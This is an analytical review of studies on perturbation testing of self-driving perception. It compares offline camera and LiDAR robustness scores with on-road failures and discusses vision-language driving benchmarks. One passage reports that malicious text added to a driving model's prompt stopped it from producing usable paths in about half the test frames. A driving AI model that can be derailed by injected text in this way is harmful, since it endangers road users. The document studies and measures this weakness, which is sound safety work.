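1. Offline, they altered a 128-second recording with 3,840 camera pictures and 640 LiDAR scans. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns them as a cloud of points.
2. On the car's own computers, they replayed recorded data to check whether each perturbation ran fast enough for live use.
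3. On the road, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h.

Of the 72 perturbations, 31 apply to LiDAR. The paper gives the number of camera perturbations as both 41 and 42, but 41 must be right because it fits the total and matches the results table.

The street is 450 metres long and has three bends, no lane markings and no junctions. Parked cars take up part of the lane. The camera system, a version of DAVE-2, had learned to steer from 292,000 pictures recorded on 150 drives along this street.

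The LiDAR system, Autoware Mini, removes the points that lie on the ground, groups the rest by how close together they are, and draws a box around each group. A planner then steers around the boxes. The grouping uses geometry rather than a neural network, so the LiDAR results are only indirect evidence about neural networks, but they do show how lost detections affect a car's driving.

The comparison between recordings and the road depends on three measures:

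- Steering error is the mean squared difference between the steering commands with and without the perturbation. The commands are in radians of steering-wheel rotation, so an error of 0.23 means a typical difference of √0.23 = 0.48 radians, or 27 degrees.
- Detection retention is the share of objects detected in the unaltered LiDAR scan that the system still detects in the altered one.
- Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the car's path and a reference region based on three normal drives.

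Steering error and detection retention both compare the system with itself, as DeepTest did, and not with a correct answer.

### Small errors offline, failures on the road

Five of the camera perturbations were too slow to use on the road. Of the remaining 36, 15 made the car fail at least once. The table shows some of the clearest mismatches between the offline and road tests, along with sun glare, where the two agree. Offline errors are averages over all five severities.

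| Camera perturbation | Offline steering error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Understeered at severities 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at severity 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (evens out brightness) | 0.65 | Completed the route at severity 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Oversteered at severities 3 to 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Oversteered at severity 5 |
| High-pass filter (keeps fine detail) | 0.10 | Collided at severity 5 |

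The contrast between raindrops and glass blur persists without averaging over severities. The highest offline error at any one severity was 1.88 for raindrops and 0.50 for glass blur.

The failures under pixelation and the high-pass filter are less convincing. Each rests on a single run, and the car passed at severity 4 in both cases. Under the high-pass filter, it covered 96% of the route before failing. The car was driven with 15 perturbations whose offline error was 0.12 or less, and it completed the route at full severity with all but these two. Two failures in 15 could be the car's normal failure rate. Under glass blur, the car failed at three consecutive severities, which is harder to attribute to chance.

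LiDAR produced some even sharper contrasts. The retention figures below are for the most damaging of the three severities.

| LiDAR perturbation | Lowest detection retention | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Random thinning of points | 65% | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Fewer laser beams | 65% | Collided at the two highest severities |
| A second form of thinning | 94% | Collided at the two highest severities |
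| Impulse noise | 95% | Failed at all three severities |

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how well the offline results predicted the results on the road. The rank correlation with failure was 0.56 for steering error in the camera system and 0.40 for lost detections with LiDAR. The position error of the LiDAR boxes had a correlation with failure of only 0.19, which is compatible with no correlation.

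They also compared the five most harmful combinations of perturbation and severity in each ranking. The lists for steering error and failure on the road had no entry in common, but this means very little. The car apparently drove each combination once, so each failure rate was either 0 or 100%. About 36 combinations tied for first place, so any choice of five among them is arbitrary.

The conclusion that offline results offer "limited guidance" therefore seems a little too strong for the camera system. Of the 17 perturbations with an offline error of at least 0.23, 13 caused a failure on the road, compared with 2 of the 19 below that level. That threshold was chosen after the road results were known, but a developer with time for only a few road tests would still benefit from testing the perturbations with the highest offline errors first, though she could not use the offline results to conclude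 that glass blur is safe.

### Feedback and flickering detections

One reason for the mismatch is feedback. After a wrong steering command, the next image in a recording still comes from the correct position, but on the road it comes from wherever the error has taken the car, which may be a position that is rare in the training data.

The squared error also hides the direction of a mistake. Suppose a perturbation turns the steering wheel 15 degrees too far left in every frame, and that this turns the front wheels by 1 degree. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, the path then has a curvature of tan(1°)/2.8 = 0.0062 per metre. After 20 metres the car is

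½ × 0.0062 × 20² ≈ 1.2 metres

off course, unless the network notices and corrects. At 20 km/h this takes 3.6 seconds. If the same error instead alternated between left and right from frame to frame, the car would hardly leave its line. Both versions have an offline error of 0.07. Averaging the signed errors over a second or so would distinguish them, and it would need no road test.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that LiDAR detections flickered during the drives, with vehicles briefly vanishing from the system's output and coming back, so the planner could not settle on a stable path. At 20 km/h, with five scans a second, the car moves 1.1 metres between scans. If the system misses a parked van in 3 of 50 scans, its coverage is 94%. Three isolated misses may do no harm, but if they occur in a row, the car travels more than 3 metres without detecting the van.

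The evidence for flickering is partly anecdotal. Within 5 metres of the car, the system detected vehicles in at least 94% of frames on average, but that figure comes only from runs that did not fail, so it does not cover the moments before a collision.

Phantom objects are another possible cause. Random points can form a group, and a planner may swerve around an obstacle that does not exist. Retention would not show this because it counts only the objects the system has lost. Impulse noise caused failures at every severity despite high retention, and phantom objects explain this at least as well as flickering does.

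### An exponential model of signal loss

In a road test, a perturbation must be applied as fast as the sensor produces data. The limits were 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 milliseconds per LiDAR scan. Five camera perturbations were too slow, including fog, at 288 milliseconds, and rain, at 40, so the road test of the camera system left out both kinds of weather.

The LiDAR weather models were much slower. Two simulations of snow, which compute how flakes scatter the laser light, took 22 and 36 seconds for a single scan. (The paper describes a third as fast enough, but its own table lists it at 874 milliseconds, without a road test.) Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore wrote simpler versions. Each point at distance d survives with probability

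P(d) = exp(−αd)

where α sets the severity. The program discards the remaining points at random and adds some false ones near the car, to imitate reflections from drops or flakes. This takes about 2 milliseconds.

The formula has the same exponential form as the one for depth-aware haze, but haze dims every distant pixel a little, while this model deletes some points and leaves the rest unchanged. Those deletions alone can make detections flicker. Suppose α is 0.02 per metre and a parked car 50 metres away normally returns ten points. Each point survives with probability exp(−1), or 37%. If the system needs at least three points to draw a box, the car disappears from about 22% of scans, at random.

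The simple fog model made the car collide at all three severities. The paper calls the simple rain and fog models "more effective" than the slow ones, meaning only that they did more damage. At its most severe, simple fog left 52% of detections, whereas the two physical models left 73% and 87%. Kar and colleagues matched the strengths of their flat and depth-aware filters, but nobody did this for the fog models, so simple fog may do more damage just because it is thicker.

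### Single objects and whole scenes

Some of the LiDAR perturbations come in two versions, one that alters the whole scan and one that alters only individual objects. For the second, the program finds vehicles and other movable objects in the unaltered scan, then changes only the points inside their bounding boxes. The two versions allow a rough comparison by granularity.

| Perturbation | Lowest retention | Average delay | Result on the road |
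|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, whole scan | 78% | 7 ms | Failed at the two highest severities |
| Gaussian noise, objects only | 88% | 109 ms | Collided at all three |
| Uniform noise, whole scan | 90% | 3 ms | Collided at the highest only |
| Uniform noise, objects only | 95% | 115 ms | Collided at all three |
| Cutout, whole scan | 91% | 114 ms | Completed the route at the highest |
| Cutout, objects only | 95% | 14 ms | Completed the route at the highest |

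Both kinds of noise caused more failures when they affected only the objects, even though the system kept more of its detections. Ranking these perturbations by how many detections the system kept would therefore rate the more harmful ones as less harmful.

The delays complicate this because finding the objects takes time, and at 20 km/h a delay of 109 milliseconds leaves the planner with positions 60 centimetres out of date. But the cutout of the whole scan, which removes patches of points, had an equally long delay, and the car still completed the route. Delay alone therefore does not cause a failure, although it might make the effect of noise worse. Adding the same delay to the whole-scan versions would show whether it does.

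### Fine-tuning and real mud

The last experiment used real disturbances. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one perturbed copy of each training picture, choosing the perturbation and severity at random, and trained DAVE-2 further on the copies and the originals. They then drove the old and new versions along the full street three times each in every condition, switching between the two. The table gives the number of completed runs.

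| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed 12 of 12 runs and the original completed 1 of 12. Three runs through the same mud on the same street resemble one another, so the runs are not independent. If they were, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 200,000 trials. Counting each condition as a single comparison gives four wins out of four, which chance would produce once in 16 trials. The true probability lies somewhere between these figures, and the result is impressive for a method that requires so few resources. In normal conditions, the fine-tuned network also stayed slightly closer to the reference path, with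 an average cross-track error of 1.02 compared with 1.18.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to other cars. The original network was so fragile that it failed two of three attempts even on a wet road, which left a lot of room for improvement. The experiment also lacked a comparison network with the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures.

The raindrop results are the most troubling in the table. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at full severity, but with real ones it failed all three runs, after covering 35% to 61% of the street. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the artificial one used a shorter route and took place on a different day. Still, a developer who had relied on the artificial test would have concluded that this network could cope with raindrops. The artificial glare test was a better guide, because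 the network failed with both artificial and real glare.

### Vision-language models that drive

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model instead of a small steering network. Two recent studies tested offline how corrupted inputs affect such models. The evidence above suggests that their results may not carry over to the road.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboDriveBench, in which a model uses recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The benchmark includes six sensor corruptions (darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur) and five corruptions of the text instructions. Its main scores are the distance between the predicted and recorded paths and the share of predictions that would end in a collision.

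| Model | Collision rate, unaltered | In darkness | Under motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language model) | 0.13% | 0.35% | 1.18% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.16% |

Liao and colleagues divide each model's collision rate under corruption by its rate on unaltered data. In darkness, UniAD has a lower collision rate than OpenEMMA, even though its ratio is much worse (269% versus 96%). OpenEMMA's rate hardly changes because it was already high, as the researchers acknowledge. Their own model, RoboDriveVLM, does well on both the ratio and the collision rate, but in this version it also receives LiDAR and radar data, which UniAD does not.

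Text changes could do more harm than image changes. Deleting words from the instructions raised the collision rate of RoboDriveVLM's camera-only version from 0.18% to 1.10%. Adding malicious text to the prompt stopped the full model from producing a usable path in 2,916 frames, about half of the test.

The benchmark penalizes such frames too leniently. It multiplies the score by one plus the share of unusable answers, which at most doubles the score, even for a model that almost never answers. DriveVLM, another of the models, gave 673 unusable answers under the malicious text but had fewer collisions in the remaining frames. Its final score was 83%, which, taken literally, would mean that the attack made it safer.

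A driving model that detects when its view is impaired could slow down or hand over to a person. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether five models can detect such impairment. The models answered questions about pictures of driving scenes altered by glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens.

On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, from 42.1% to 29.5%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the whole gap is overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% in glare, so it barely changed even though the model lost almost a third of its correct answers. The same calculation for Gemma4-E4B gives about 93% in both cases.

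A model's confidence can be too high on average and still be useful if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Mammen and colleagues measured this with a separate uncertainty score that takes the image into account. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the chance that the score rated a correct answer as less uncertain than a wrong one fell from 65% on clear images to 52% in glare, compared with 50% for random guessing.

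On questions from the French driving theory test, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy stayed between 53.8% and 56.4% under every picture perturbation tested. The model may be robust to these perturbations, or it may answer largely from the wording of the questions. Running the test without the pictures would show how much they contribute.

The researchers also tried to make the models rely more on the relevant parts of each picture. The gains varied by model and task. Accuracy on the theory questions rose by 7 to 8 percentage points for Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a model built for driving, but its confidence became less reliable. For one model, the method took up to 3 seconds per question, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres.

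### How much of this is context-sensitive

Very little of this testing is strictly context-sensitive. Noise, blur and colour filters follow the same rule whatever the picture shows. Even the rain and smoke in the road study reuse masks that the program prepared in advance. In the vision-language study by Mammen and colleagues, the fog is a smooth random pattern that does not depend on distance, and the glare appears at a random place in the picture, regardless of where the sun is.

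The clearest exceptions are the LiDAR perturbations that first locate the objects in the scan. Seven of the 31 do so, and five of those seven were fast enough to be among the 56 perturbations that the car drove with. The exponential weather models are a borderline case because their effect depends on distance, but each LiDAR point already contains its distance, so one fixed formula is enough.

Even the five exceptions only add noise to objects, remove parts of them or create ghosts. None changes a van into a bus or recolors it green, as SEFAR does in single images. Making such edits while the test car is moving would be much harder, because the edited van would have to look consistent from every angle and each frame would have to be edited within 33 milliseconds. A tester could instead park a real green van on the street.

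### One street at 20 km/h

The road study reports more than 48 hours of driving, but its 119 perturbation runs and 30 fine-tuning runs add up to less than three and a half hours, since a run of 450 metres at 20 km/h takes 81 seconds.

The failures were also concentrated in a few places. With the camera system, they clustered at five points on the route, three of them near the middle. With LiDAR, most collisions happened at one spot near the start. Many different perturbations therefore caused failures at the same few difficult places, and some of these perturbations might have caused none on a straighter street. The network had trained on the test street in a different season, so the study does not test how perturbations affect driving on an unfamiliar road.

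The few clear cases here are enough to show that an offline test can mislead in both directions, but too few to show how often it does or to rank perturbations whose results differ by only a run or two. Repeating each surprising case five times would take an afternoon and would be more useful than testing another ten perturbations.

Speed limits the results as well. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use a standard formula for the distance in metres that a car needs to stop:

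distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of 1 second, a car at 48 km/h needs 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). At 20 km/h, the same formula gives 8 and 12 metres.

Vassilev and colleagues turn this into a test for object detectors. The average confidence of five detectors must reach a set threshold before the car comes within its stopping distance of a stop sign. They found that poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, did the most harm, and that the harm grew with distance. An average over five detectors does not describe the one detector in a particular car, but the criterion relates an offline result to whether a car could stop in time. Real rain makes the criterion harder to meet because it obscures the sign and lengthens the stopping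 distance. Artificial rain in the camera feed of a car on a dry street only obscures the sign.
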